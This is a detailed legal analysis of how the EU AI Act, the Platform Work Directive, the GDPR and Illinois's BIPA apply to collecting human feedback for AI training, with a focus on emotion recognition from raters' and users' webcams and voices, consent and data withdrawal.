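Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the AI Act leave room for genuine experiments. The European Commission accepts, for example, that researchers may study how people react to subliminal or deceptive AI, even though the Act bans harmful uses of those techniques. A university that repeats the webcam study to test whether gaze predicts preferences, and publishes its results, has a strong claim to the exemption in Article 2(6). A company that tests an unfinished emotion classifier in its laboratory can invoke Article 2(8). Both organisations must still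 follow data protection law and the usual ethical standards for research.

The exclusions become much weaker once the classifier works and the company starts to rely on it. The classifier that scores the raters is a separate AI system from the chatbot, and it is no longer in development, even if the chatbot is not yet on the market. The lab is using the classifier in-house for its intended purpose, which is one way to put a system into service. The lab may argue that it is only developing the chatbot, but if developing one system excused the use of another, a call centre could score its employees' anger all day as long as it used the scores to train a new model, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

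Article 2(6) is unlikely to exempt the lab either, because improving a commercial product is not a solely scientific purpose. The European Commission states in its transparency guidance that the Act's disclosure duties apply again when someone uses a research system's outputs for other purposes. Satisfaction scores used to train a commercial chatbot would be such outputs. The same reasoning could apply to a company that trains its product on emotion scores from a university's research system.

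The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The European Commission gives the example of a town that recruits volunteers to test facial recognition in the streets during carnival. The volunteers' agreement doesn't bring the test within the exclusion. By analogy, a lab that tests its emotion classifier on raters doing their normal paid work at home would struggle to argue that the test takes place in a laboratory. The Act has a procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but it doesn't lift the bans in Article 5.

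The boundary between a pilot and normal use is a matter of degree, and only the Court of Justice can settle it. A lab that wants to rely on the research exclusions should at least keep the experiment short and separate from paid production work, and keep its outputs out of any model the lab plans to release.

### A worked example from Dublin

A lab in Dublin pays people to work from home, comparing pairs of spoken answers from its chatbot and clicking on the one they prefer. While they listen, a program on their laptops measures their facial movements through the webcam and gives each answer a satisfaction score from 0 to 100. The lab trains its reward model on the clicks and scores.

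All five conditions hold. The lab has put the program into service for its own use. Satisfaction is on the Act's list of emotions, and measurements of facial movements are biometric data. The raters are at work even though they are at home, and the lab has no medical or safety reason. The research exclusions don't apply, because the scores feed a commercial product every week. The webcam scoring is illegal, so the lab has to drop it.

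| Change to the plan | Does the ban still apply? |
|---|---|
| The raters sign a consent form | Yes |
| The lab recruits volunteers to do the same work | Yes |
| The lab renames the score "engagement" | Almost certainly |
| A data vendor runs the program on the lab's instructions | Yes |
| The program predicts the rater's click instead of satisfaction | Disputed |
| The lab stores the video but never analyses it | No |
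| The lab keeps only the clicks and typed comments | No |

The lab loses little by dropping the score, because the raters already click on the answer they prefer. The score could show how strongly they feel, but the lab can ask them to rate that on a scale. It can also let raters explain their choice aloud and use a transcript.

### Raters who work through platforms

The Dublin lab hired its raters directly. Developers who find raters through an online platform also have to consider the EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). It protects people who do platform work in the EU, whether or not they are employees and wherever the platform has its headquarters. Workers hired through a subcontractor get the same protection.

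Article 7 forbids platforms to use certain automated systems to process "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker. It also forbids them to infer such states from other personal data. It has no exception for consent or for medical or safety reasons, and it covers applicants from the start of recruitment. Platforms also may not collect data while a person is not offering or performing work, so a webcam that keeps running during a break is a separate problem.

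Article 7 goes further than the AI Act in one respect, because it isn't limited to biometric data. A platform that scans raters' typed comments for frustration would not break the AI Act's emotion ban, but it could break Article 7. An ordinary rating should be safe, since it describes the answer and not the worker. A question such as "How did this answer make you feel?" is riskier, because the reply describes the worker's emotional state.

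Article 7 applies only to particular kinds of automated system, and it is unclear whether a tool that gathers training data is one of them. The Directive defines automated monitoring systems as those that monitor, supervise or evaluate people's work performance or "the activities carried out within the work environment", or that support such monitoring. A platform could argue that it is evaluating the chatbot, not supervising the rater. But the definition lists activities separately from performance and expressly includes collecting personal data. Software that tracks a rater's face throughout a task fits that definition reasonably well, whatever the platform does with the results. A court could still decide that "monitoring" implies an intent to manage the worker.

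Article 7(3) makes it harder for a platform to argue that its data is only for training. It extends the rules to any automated system that takes or supports decisions affecting platform workers "in any manner". Training data rarely stays separate from such decisions, because developers want to remove careless work, as Chang and colleagues did. If a platform used gaze or facial data to find careless workers, and the results influenced who got paid or received more tasks, Article 7(3) would apply. To argue that the data is only for training, the platform would have to keep it out of decisions about pay, quality scores and task allocation.

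These duties fall on the platform, not the developer who buys the data, but platforms may refuse tasks that involve a webcam. The platform must also assess the data protection risks of its monitoring systems, ask workers for their views and tell them what kinds of data the systems collect.

Because this is a directive, companies' duties come from the national laws that put it into effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each government has reported, but the list may be incomplete so soon after the deadline, so a developer should check the law of each country where its raters work. If a government is late, a worker generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but the AI Act and the GDPR apply in every member state regardless.

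### Users may be watched, but they must be told

The webcam program from Dublin becomes legal under the AI Act if the lab uses it on customers instead of raters. The Act treats workers and students differently because their employers and schools have power over them, whereas a customer can usually close the app. Point 1(c) of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as "high-risk". A company may use a high-risk system if it meets technical and organisational requirements.

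The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain two examples that closely resemble AI feedback. In one, a games company tracks players' faces, posture and gaze to measure excitement or frustration, and uses the results to improve the game. In the other, a call centre analyses customers' tone, pitch and volume to gauge their satisfaction. Both systems are high-risk, the call centre's even if it cannot identify the caller. The Commission also warns that companion chatbots could be high-risk if they read emotions from voice or video calls.

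The Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), they also cover an exemption in Article 6(3), which removes some low-impact systems from the high-risk category. The exemption is unlikely to help here because it is not available to systems that profile people, and EU law defines profiling to include the automated evaluation of someone's personal preferences and interests.

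The high-risk requirements, which include risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material, but left the emotion ban and the research exclusions unchanged.

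A system put on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. This could benefit a company that releases an emotion-reading feature early, but the company may lose that advantage if it keeps redesigning its classifier to suit new models.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required companies that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it, clearly and at the latest when the exposure begins. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary of the final guidelines, mentions a game that captures players' expressions and a wearable device that infers mood. For a voice chatbot that scores its users' tone, a sentence deep in the privacy policy would hardly be enough. The company must also inform anyone else whose emotions the system reads, such as a partner who joins the conversation, which is difficult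 if the only notice appeared when the account holder signed up.

Telling people about a banned practice does not make it legal, and the European Commission gives emotion recognition at work as an example. This matters because many chatbot users are at work or school. Judging by the language-learning example, the ban probably applies if an employer requires its staff to use a chatbot that reads their emotions, even though the developer thinks of them as users. A cautious developer would switch emotion recognition off for business and school accounts. Employees who use a personal account in the office are harder to detect, but the Commission's guidelines are more lenient when a system aimed at other people picks up workers' emotions incidentally, if the company takes precautions.

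The Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to all users. A developer who detected distress in users' voices and trained a chatbot to keep lonely people talking could break one of these bans if serious harm was likely.

### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine depends on which rule a company breaks. For large companies, it is a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

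| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education (AI Act, Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Failing to inform people, or breaking the high-risk rules once they apply (AI Act) | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Processing platform workers' emotional data (Platform Work Directive, Article 7) | €20 million or 4% of turnover |

Under the AI Act, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two maximum fines. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000 for using a banned system. The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, but not for banned practices.

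Which authority enforces the Act depends on the technology. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office alone enforces it for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A chatbot developer that used its own general-purpose model to read users' emotions would answer to the AI Office, which can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A small webcam classifier that doesn't use such a model would usually be a matter for national authorities. Many of these were slow to start work. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026.

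The Future of Privacy Forum cites an enforcement case that predates the AI Act. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded calls. It ordered the bank to stop the emotion analysis and stressed that employees were in a weak position to object. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data rather than biometric data and still found the analysis unlawful, so a feedback plan that complies with the AI Act can still break the GDPR.

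## Finding a lawful ground under the GDPR

Feedback collection that the AI Act allows must still comply with the GDPR, which requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. For ratings and typed comments, a developer can usually rely on its legitimate interest in improving the product, if people know about the use and can object. Scoring users' emotions from their voices or faces will usually require consent. Raters can also consent to being recorded, but their consent is valid only if they can refuse without losing work or pay.

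### Which feedback is sensitive

Even a rating with no comment is personal data if someone can link it to the person who gave it. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that an opinion necessarily relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking. The case concerned comments that shareholders and creditors of a failed bank had sent to an EU agency. A rater's reason for preferring an answer is also an opinion, and the choice of answer arguably is too.

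Processing personal data requires a lawful ground under Article 6, and processing special category data also requires an exception under Article 9. Special category data include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and biometric data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone.

The GDPR defines biometric data narrowly. Under Article 4(14), data are biometric only if they result from technical processing of a person's characteristics and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Article 9 treats biometric data as special category data only when they are processed to uniquely identify someone. A lab that measures a user's smile and outputs "satisfaction 72" isn't trying to find out who the user is, so the score is normally ordinary personal data. A vendor that compares a rater's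 face with a stored template every morning, to check that the right person is working, is using special category data.

The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no identification requirement, so the same webcam measurements can be biometric data under that Act but not under the GDPR. Conversely, the GDPR protects sensitive facts in plain text, which the AI Act's definition does not cover.

| What the developer does | Biometric data under the AI Act? | Special category data under the GDPR? |
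|---|---|---|
| Stores a voice recording | Not until software extracts measurements | Not because of the voice, but the words may be sensitive |
| Scores satisfaction from facial movements | Yes | Usually not |
| Predicts a preference from mouse tracks | Probably | Usually not |
| Uses a voiceprint to check a rater's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Infers depression from tone of voice | Yes | Yes, as health data |
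| Stores a typed complaint that mentions a diagnosis | No | Yes, as health data |

The Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly to cover data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of private interests online. The declarations named spouses and partners but didn't mention sexual orientation. The Court held that the declarations were special category data because readers could deduce an official's orientation from the partner's name.

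Later cases went further. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court applied Article 9 to records of visits to websites and apps on sensitive subjects, regardless of whether the inference about the user was correct or the company wanted to make it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the customer might be buying them for someone else.

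These cases help show when an emotion score becomes sensitive, though none of them involved emotion software. A label such as "irritated by this answer" reveals little about anyone's health, but "shows signs of depression" is health data even if the classifier is wrong. A log of one user's stress over several months is harder to classify, because someone could use it to draw conclusions about the user's mental health. Brain and heart recordings carry a similar risk, since those a lab collects to detect surprise may also contain signs of epilepsy or an irregular heartbeat.

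Ordinary ratings can be sensitive too. A rater who consistently prefers one side's answers about abortion reveals something about their politics or religion. A lab can reduce this problem by separating names from ratings early and keeping such questions out of tasks that don't need them.

Chat logs are harder to clean because users often tell chatbots about their illnesses. The Court held in *Meta* that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, Article 9 applies to the whole set if it contains a single sensitive item. On a literal reading, almost any large collection of chats would therefore need an Article 9 exception. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a more lenient view of sensitive data that happened to be among public Facebook and Instagram posts, and refused to stop Meta from training AI on those posts. But this was one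 national court ruling in urgent proceedings, so a developer should still filter out health and political content before training.

### When legitimate interest is enough

Legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f), is the most convenient ground for a developer because it doesn't require anyone's agreement. The developer must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights and interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's data protection authorities, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that developing a chatbot to assist users can be a legitimate interest.

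Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks pass the test easily. Users give them on purpose, expect the developer to read them, and reveal little. Training on the messages that follow an answer is harder to justify, because people write them to get help and may not expect anyone to reuse them. The developer has a much stronger case if it clearly tells users about this, offers a working opt-out, and removes names and sensitive details.

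Whether a developer needs a signal depends partly on the technical evidence. In the webcam study by Chang and colleagues, gaze data without mouse data improved the tuned models no more than text did, so a developer would struggle to argue from this study that it needs to track users' eyes. The case for collecting mouse tracks is stronger, although no one has yet confirmed their advantage on a real product.

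Large-scale collection tends to fail at the balancing step. In the *Meta* case, the Court doubted that "product improvement" could justify extensive tracking that users didn't expect. The Cologne court accepted Meta's interest in AI training, but the posts were public and Meta had given users a chance to object. Private conversations with a chatbot deserve more protection than public posts. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

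A developer who tracks mouse movements may need consent even if legitimate interest would be enough under the GDPR. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners, generally requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device. A script that sends the pointer's position to the developer ten times a second probably falls under this rule, unless the service needs it to work.

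### The Budapest Bank decision

The Hungarian data protection authority's decision against Budapest Bank shows how the test applies to emotion analysis. The bank ran speech software on recordings of its customer service calls. The authority began investigating in September 2021 and examined the period since May 2018, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022).

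The software searched each call for keywords and estimated the speaker's emotional state. According to the law firm CMS, the bank stored the results with the recordings, which staff could replay in the software for up to 45 days. The software also ranked the calls and recommended which customers to deal with first. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the software used customers' moods to determine whom the bank should call back.

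The bank used the same analysis to manage both its customers and its employees. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the bank used the results to rate the quality of its call handlers' work and make them more efficient.

The bank relied on legitimate interest, but it had not properly weighed its interests against those of customers and staff. Its impact assessment identified a high risk but offered no real solution. The bank also did not tell customers that it analysed their calls partly to stop them from leaving, so, as the compliance site Conformally notes, they could not object.

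The authority issued its decision on 8 February 2022. EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists breaches of the rules on lawfulness, purpose limitation, transparency, the right to object and data protection by design. The authority concluded that only freely given, informed consent could justify analysing emotions in customers' voices. It gave the bank 60 days to comply and fined it 250 million forints, about €650,000. Enforcement Tracker ranks this first among the 75 Hungarian fines it lists.

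A chatbot developer could argue that its case is different because the bank used emotion scores to decide how to treat particular people, whereas a developer might use a score once for training and then delete it. This reduces the harm to the user and should count in the developer's favour. But chatbot users, like the bank's callers, speak to get something done and don't expect software to assess their feelings. The decision doesn't bind authorities in other countries, but a developer who relies on legitimate interest to score users' tone would still be taking a considerable risk.

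### Consent from raters

Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and under Article 7 it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Regulators doubt that workers can consent freely. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent* explain that an employee is unlikely to feel free to refuse an employer's request, and that consent should not be the ground for most data processing at work.

The guidelines allow exceptions. In one example, a film crew wants to record in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for consent. Their consent is valid because anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming and suffers no penalty.

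A vendor could organise rating work in the same way. Suppose it wants to record raters explaining their choices aloud and to train on the recordings. It could offer the same tasks with a text box, at the same hourly rate and with as much work available. It should also prevent the people who allocate future tasks from seeing who refused. If only spoken tasks are available in a given week, a rater who needs the income doesn't have a real choice.

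Extra pay is a harder case. The guidelines don't rule out every incentive, but the company has to show that people could still refuse freely. A small payment for the time it takes to set up a microphone seems defensible, but doubling the rate for anyone who turns on a webcam would put pressure on the people who most need the money.

For rating work, a contract is sometimes a better lawful ground than consent. A vendor can rely on its contract with a rater to record which tasks the rater completed, because it needs those records to pay them. Collecting the ratings may also be necessary to perform the contract, since producing ratings is the job. The vendor would find it much harder to argue that a contract for choosing between two answers requires a permanent recording of the rater's face.

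The choice of ground matters because the developer can't easily change it later. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company that has problems with the validity of consent may not switch retrospectively to legitimate interest. A vendor that asks for consent "to be on the safe side" may therefore be left without a valid ground for processing that it could have justified another way.

### Consent from users

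Users are freer to refuse than raters, but a developer can undermine their consent by making it a condition of using the product. Under Article 7(4), that condition weighs against the consent being freely given if the data isn't needed to provide the service. A voice chatbot has to process speech to answer a question, but it doesn't have to score the speaker's irritation for a later training run, so the developer should ask for consent to the scoring separately and leave it off by default.

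In the *Meta* case, the Court held that users must be able to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the service entirely. The company may have to offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. For a voice chatbot, the simplest alternative is the same chatbot with emotion scoring switched off.

The request also has to describe what the developer does. "Help us improve our services" is too vague. A better request would explain that software estimates from the user's voice whether they are pleased with an answer, that the developer trains its models on the result, and how long it keeps the recording. If the software may reveal something about the user's health, the developer needs explicit consent under Article 9, such as a clear statement that the user confirms by ticking a box.

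A user can't consent for other people whose voices the microphone picks up. The developer could limit the problem by having software on the device discard other voices before sending anything. But to recognise the user's voice, the software needs a voiceprint, which is special category data and would require the user's explicit consent. A button that the user holds down while speaking may therefore be a better solution.

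### The research route

The GDPR makes several allowances for scientific research, but "research" is not a separate ground in Article 6. A public university will often rely on its public task, and a company on legitimate interest or consent. For special category data, the research exception in Article 9(2)(j) applies only on the basis of EU or national law, so a lab has to check the law of the country concerned. Article 89 also requires safeguards, such as collecting as little data as possible.

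An experiment that tests whether EEG reveals disagreement with an answer, with a written protocol and published results, has a good claim to be scientific research. Private funding doesn't disqualify it. Collecting the same signal every week to tune a commercial chatbot looks like product development, even if qualified scientists run it. Agreeing to take part in a study is different from consenting to data processing under the GDPR, so the consent form that an ethics committee requires doesn't necessarily provide GDPR consent.

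### Impact assessments and new purposes

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. Under EU guidelines, processing that shows two of nine warning signs usually requires an assessment. Tracking raters' eyes with a webcam shows at least three, since it evaluates people, uses new technology and concerns workers, who count as vulnerable under the guidelines because of their position. Collecting thumbs-up clicks alone would rarely require an assessment.

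The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and the measures against them. A developer should include the results of a small trial that compares the new signal with ratings alone. If the signal adds nothing, the project should end there. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the developer to consult the data protection authority before starting.

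The developer must also decide on the purpose before collecting the data. Suppose a vendor records raters' screens and voices to check the quality of their work, and a lab later offers to buy the recordings for training. Article 6(4) requires the vendor to consider how closely the purposes are related, what the raters expected and how the new use could affect them. Quality control and AI training are not obviously compatible. If the vendor collected the recordings with consent, it generally needs new consent for the new purpose.

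### Withdrawal after the model has learned

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but the developer has to stop using the data. Under Article 17, it must normally erase the data too, unless it has another ground for keeping them. People can also object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the developer may then have to stop using the data and erase them. The developer has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for difficult requests.

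A developer can easily erase the recording, the measurements and the preference labels if it has kept track of whose they are. It is harder to determine whether the developer must also change the reward model, because that depends on whether the model still contains personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it or obtain such data through queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case from the developer's documentation.

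A reward model is more likely to pass than a chatbot. It returns a single number, so nobody can prompt it to reproduce a user's message. An attacker may still guess from unusual scores whether a particular conversation was in the training data, and someone with the whole model can examine more than its scores. A reward model that stores a separate profile of each rater's preferences would clearly fail, because the profile is personal data. The developer should delete that profile when the rater withdraws.

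The chatbot needs its own assessment. One rater's choices among hundreds of thousands are unlikely to leave anything in the chatbot that identifies that rater. But a chatbot trained directly on the text of users' conversations might repeat some of it.

Developers collect feedback in rounds, so they can prepare for people to withdraw consent. A developer can immediately remove a person's records and train the next reward model without them, which takes far less compute than training a large language model from scratch. But if the current model contains the person's data, the developer can't simply wait for the next convenient release.

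The consequences are more serious if the developer never had a lawful ground. According to the Opinion, an authority may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase some or all of the dataset, or even the model. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later use, but the authority can still punish the unlawful training. A lab that deploys someone else's model is also expected to check whether it was trained lawfully, so labs that buy reward models or preference data should ask vendors for evidence of the lawful ground.

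### What the proposed amendments would change

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The GDPR changes are still only a proposal, whereas the separate Digital Omnibus on AI has already postponed parts of the AI Act. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the Commission wanted to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI, and to create an exception for special category data that ends up in training sets.

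National governments were divided. In April 2026, a draft from the Council, which represents them, rejected the legitimate-interest provision, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, the Council reversed course and agreed on a position that includes it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can't start before then. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), so the final text could change considerably.

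The Council's new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already rely on this ground, so the article would mainly make their position more secure. People would keep the right to object, and companies would still have to balance their interests against those of the people concerned.

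The privacy campaign group noyb is much more critical. Its *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that existing law already requires the promised safeguards. Repeating those safeguards does add little, but the claim that companies would automatically prevail is less convincing. An earlier draft, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), stated that legitimate interest gives way when a person's interests override it, particularly if that person is a child. Still, a company that can cite an article written for AI will start any dispute in a stronger position, and authorities may find it harder to challenge training on ordinary chats.

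The exception for special category data would help feedback projects less. Cornelißen explains that it covers only sensitive data that get into the training set incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council's June draft excluded sensitive data that people provide to an AI system already in use, as well as sensitive data about someone's voice or image that a developer uses more than incidentally. If the final law follows that draft, a developer couldn't use the exception for a health problem that a user mentions to a chatbot, or for a voice classifier designed to detect depression.

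The June draft would also permit some biometric identity checks if the person keeps sole control of the biometric data. A vendor might verify raters against templates stored on the raters' own phones, or in the vendor's database if the templates are encrypted and only the raters hold the keys. The exception wouldn't cover face templates that the vendor could decrypt.

Under the proposed Article 25a, feedback that a lab buys from a vendor would not count as personal data for the lab if the vendor replaced names with codes and the lab had no realistic way to identify the raters. The Court of Justice already took a similar approach in *EDPS v SRB*, although it also held that whoever collects data must tell people who will receive it. Article 25a would be of little use for recordings of faces and voices, which can identify someone without a name. Cornelißen notes that a vendor processing the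 data on the lab's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR.

For mouse tracking, the Council wants to keep the consent rule in the ePrivacy Directive and add a short list of exemptions. One covers a company's own audience statistics, but only if they are anonymous, aggregated and used for no other purpose. Training a reward model on individual mouse tracks wouldn't qualify. Users could refuse with one click, and the company would then have to wait at least four months before asking again.

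Changes to the right of access, which lets people see what data a company holds about them, could reduce raters' protection. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal weakens workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and raters could use them to find out whether a vendor had scored their faces or voices. The Council's June draft would let companies refuse requests made only to cause harm, a narrower ground for refusal than in the Commission's original wording. A rater in a pay dispute might still have to argue about motives before seeing any data.

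## Meeting Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) restricts voiceprints and face scans, but not ratings, typed comments, mouse movements or brain signals. A company needs a signed release before it collects a voiceprint or face scan from someone in Illinois, and a data vendor can't sell either one even if the rater agrees. Courts have not settled when an ordinary voice recording counts as a voiceprint, so a developer should get a release before recording anyone's voice or face.

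BIPA matters to companies mainly because private individuals can sue under it. Since *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a 2019 Illinois Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have not had to prove that a violation harmed them. *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) reports thousands of lawsuits in about a decade, most over employers' fingerprint time clocks. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a suit over face recognition.

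### What the Act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) contains a closed list of "biometric identifiers": retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning anything that a company derives from an identifier and uses to identify someone, such as a code that a vendor computes from a rater's voiceprint to recognise them at the next login.

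BIPA's list of biometric identifiers doesn't include gaze paths, typing rhythm, pulse or EEG, although the European Commission treats all of them as biometric data under the AI Act. BIPA doesn't mention emotions either. A program that labels a rater "irritated" can violate BIPA only if it collects a biometric identifier to produce that label.

The Act excludes writing samples, photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour. The exclusion for writing samples confirms that typed comments are safe. The exclusion for photographs covers the picture but not necessarily what software extracts from it. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court treated the creation of face templates from users' uploaded photos as the harm that BIPA targets. The Act mentions neither video nor sound recordings.

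BIPA has no general exception for research, but some organisations that do research are exempt. The Act exempts state and local government agencies, as well as financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. Several federal courts have applied the financial exemption to private universities because they handle student loans. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* describes a proposed class action that accuses Meta of training AI on the faces of Facebook and Instagram users. In November 2026, Meta asked an Illinois federal court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the same exemption covers it because it owns a financial services subsidiary. If that argument succeeded, a large AI developer might be able to avoid the Act by owning a payments business.

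### Five duties, and what consent changes

Section 15 imposes five duties. A person's consent is essential to one of them, relaxes another and makes no difference to the rest.

| Duty | What the company must do | Effect of consent |
|---|---|---|
| Retention policy, 15(a) | Publish a schedule for keeping and destroying biometric data, and follow it | None |
| Notice and release, 15(b) | Explain the collection in writing and get a written release before it starts | Makes collection lawful |
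| No sale or profit, 15(c) | Not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data | None |
| Limits on disclosure, 15(d) | Not pass the data to others | Permits disclosure |
| Security, 15(e) | Protect the data with reasonable care for its industry, and at least as well as its other confidential data | None |

Under the Act's retention rule, a company must destroy biometric data once the data has served its original purpose, or within three years of the company's last interaction with the person, whichever comes first. This is awkward for developers, who train in rounds and like to keep old data for later models. If the stated purpose is to train one reward model, the developer has to destroy the data when that training ends. A broader purpose, such as training reward models over the next two years, lets the developer keep the data longer but still has to be specific.

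Any company that obtains biometric data must get a release, even if it buys the data. A lab that receives voiceprints from a vendor therefore needs its own release, or at least a form that names both the lab and the vendor.

An employer may make the release a condition of employment. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a rater's consent is valid only if the rater can refuse without losing work, so a form that satisfies Illinois law may not be valid in the EU. The Act's wording on employment may not cover contractors and platform workers, but they can still give informed written consent. Since August 2024, the Act has expressly allowed electronic signatures. It gives people no express right to withdraw consent.

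### Why the ban on profiting hits data vendors hardest

Suppose a vendor records raters explaining their choices aloud and sells the files to a lab. BIPA does not prohibit the sale if the files are only recordings, but if they count as voiceprints, the sale is illegal even if every rater has signed a form permitting it. The statute is fairly clear on this, because legislators included consent in the rules on collection and disclosure but not in section 15(c), which covers sales.

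The words "otherwise profit" are less clear. On the widest reading, a phone company that saves money by verifying callers with voiceprints would break the Act even if every caller had signed a release, which would leave the release requirement with very little purpose. Courts have tended to read the phrase more narrowly. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, described section 15(c) as a ban on operating a market in biometric data.

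*Vance v. Microsoft*, from the same year, is closer to AI training. The plaintiffs argued that Microsoft had profited by using a dataset of annotated faces to improve its face recognition products. A federal court in Seattle dismissed that claim, reasoning that section 15(c) applies when a company gives someone access to biometric data and gets something of value in return. Selling a product could qualify, but only if the biometric data are so much a part of the product that selling it also spreads the data.

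On this reading, a lab that trains its own reward model on raters' voices is fairly safe, since the model outputs a score and gives customers no access to anyone's voice. A speech model that can imitate the people it learned from would be harder to defend. The vendor has the weakest position because its business is selling data.

A vendor could avoid the problem by selling only ratings and transcripts. Alternatively, the lab could record the raters through its own software and pay the vendor for recruiting and managing them. That arrangement is more convincing if the lab pays for hours worked rather than hours of speech delivered.

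### Does a measurement have to identify someone?

BIPA's definition of "biometric information" covers only information used to identify someone, but its definition of "biometric identifier" is a list with no such condition. Companies argue that a face scan isn't an identifier if it can't identify anyone, while plaintiffs argue that it qualifies because it is on the list.

The leading decision, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), favours the companies. Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software cropped and straightened each face, converted it into a string of numbers called a face signature, compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends, and deleted it a fraction of a second later. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Meta in an opinion by Judge Ryan Nelson. The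 court held that an item on the Act's list of biometric identifiers counts only if it can identify a person, because that is what "identifier" means.

The court decided the rest of the case on the evidence. A Meta product manager stated that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature or use it to identify someone without a Facebook account. Zellmer replied that signatures could be used to predict age and gender and included the coordinates of the face within the photo. The court was not persuaded. The software had once matched Zellmer to a woman, and even a correct prediction of gender would only halve the number of people someone could be.

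The court in *Zellmer* also rejected the idea that BIPA protects only a company's own customers. If a microphone records a rater's partner in the background and software makes a voiceprint of the partner, the rater's release is no defence. The court left open whether creating an identifier and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

Goldman (2024) points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that the Ninth Circuit is not normally the leading authority on Illinois law. Its decision doesn't bind courts in Illinois, and the Illinois Supreme Court could read the Act differently.

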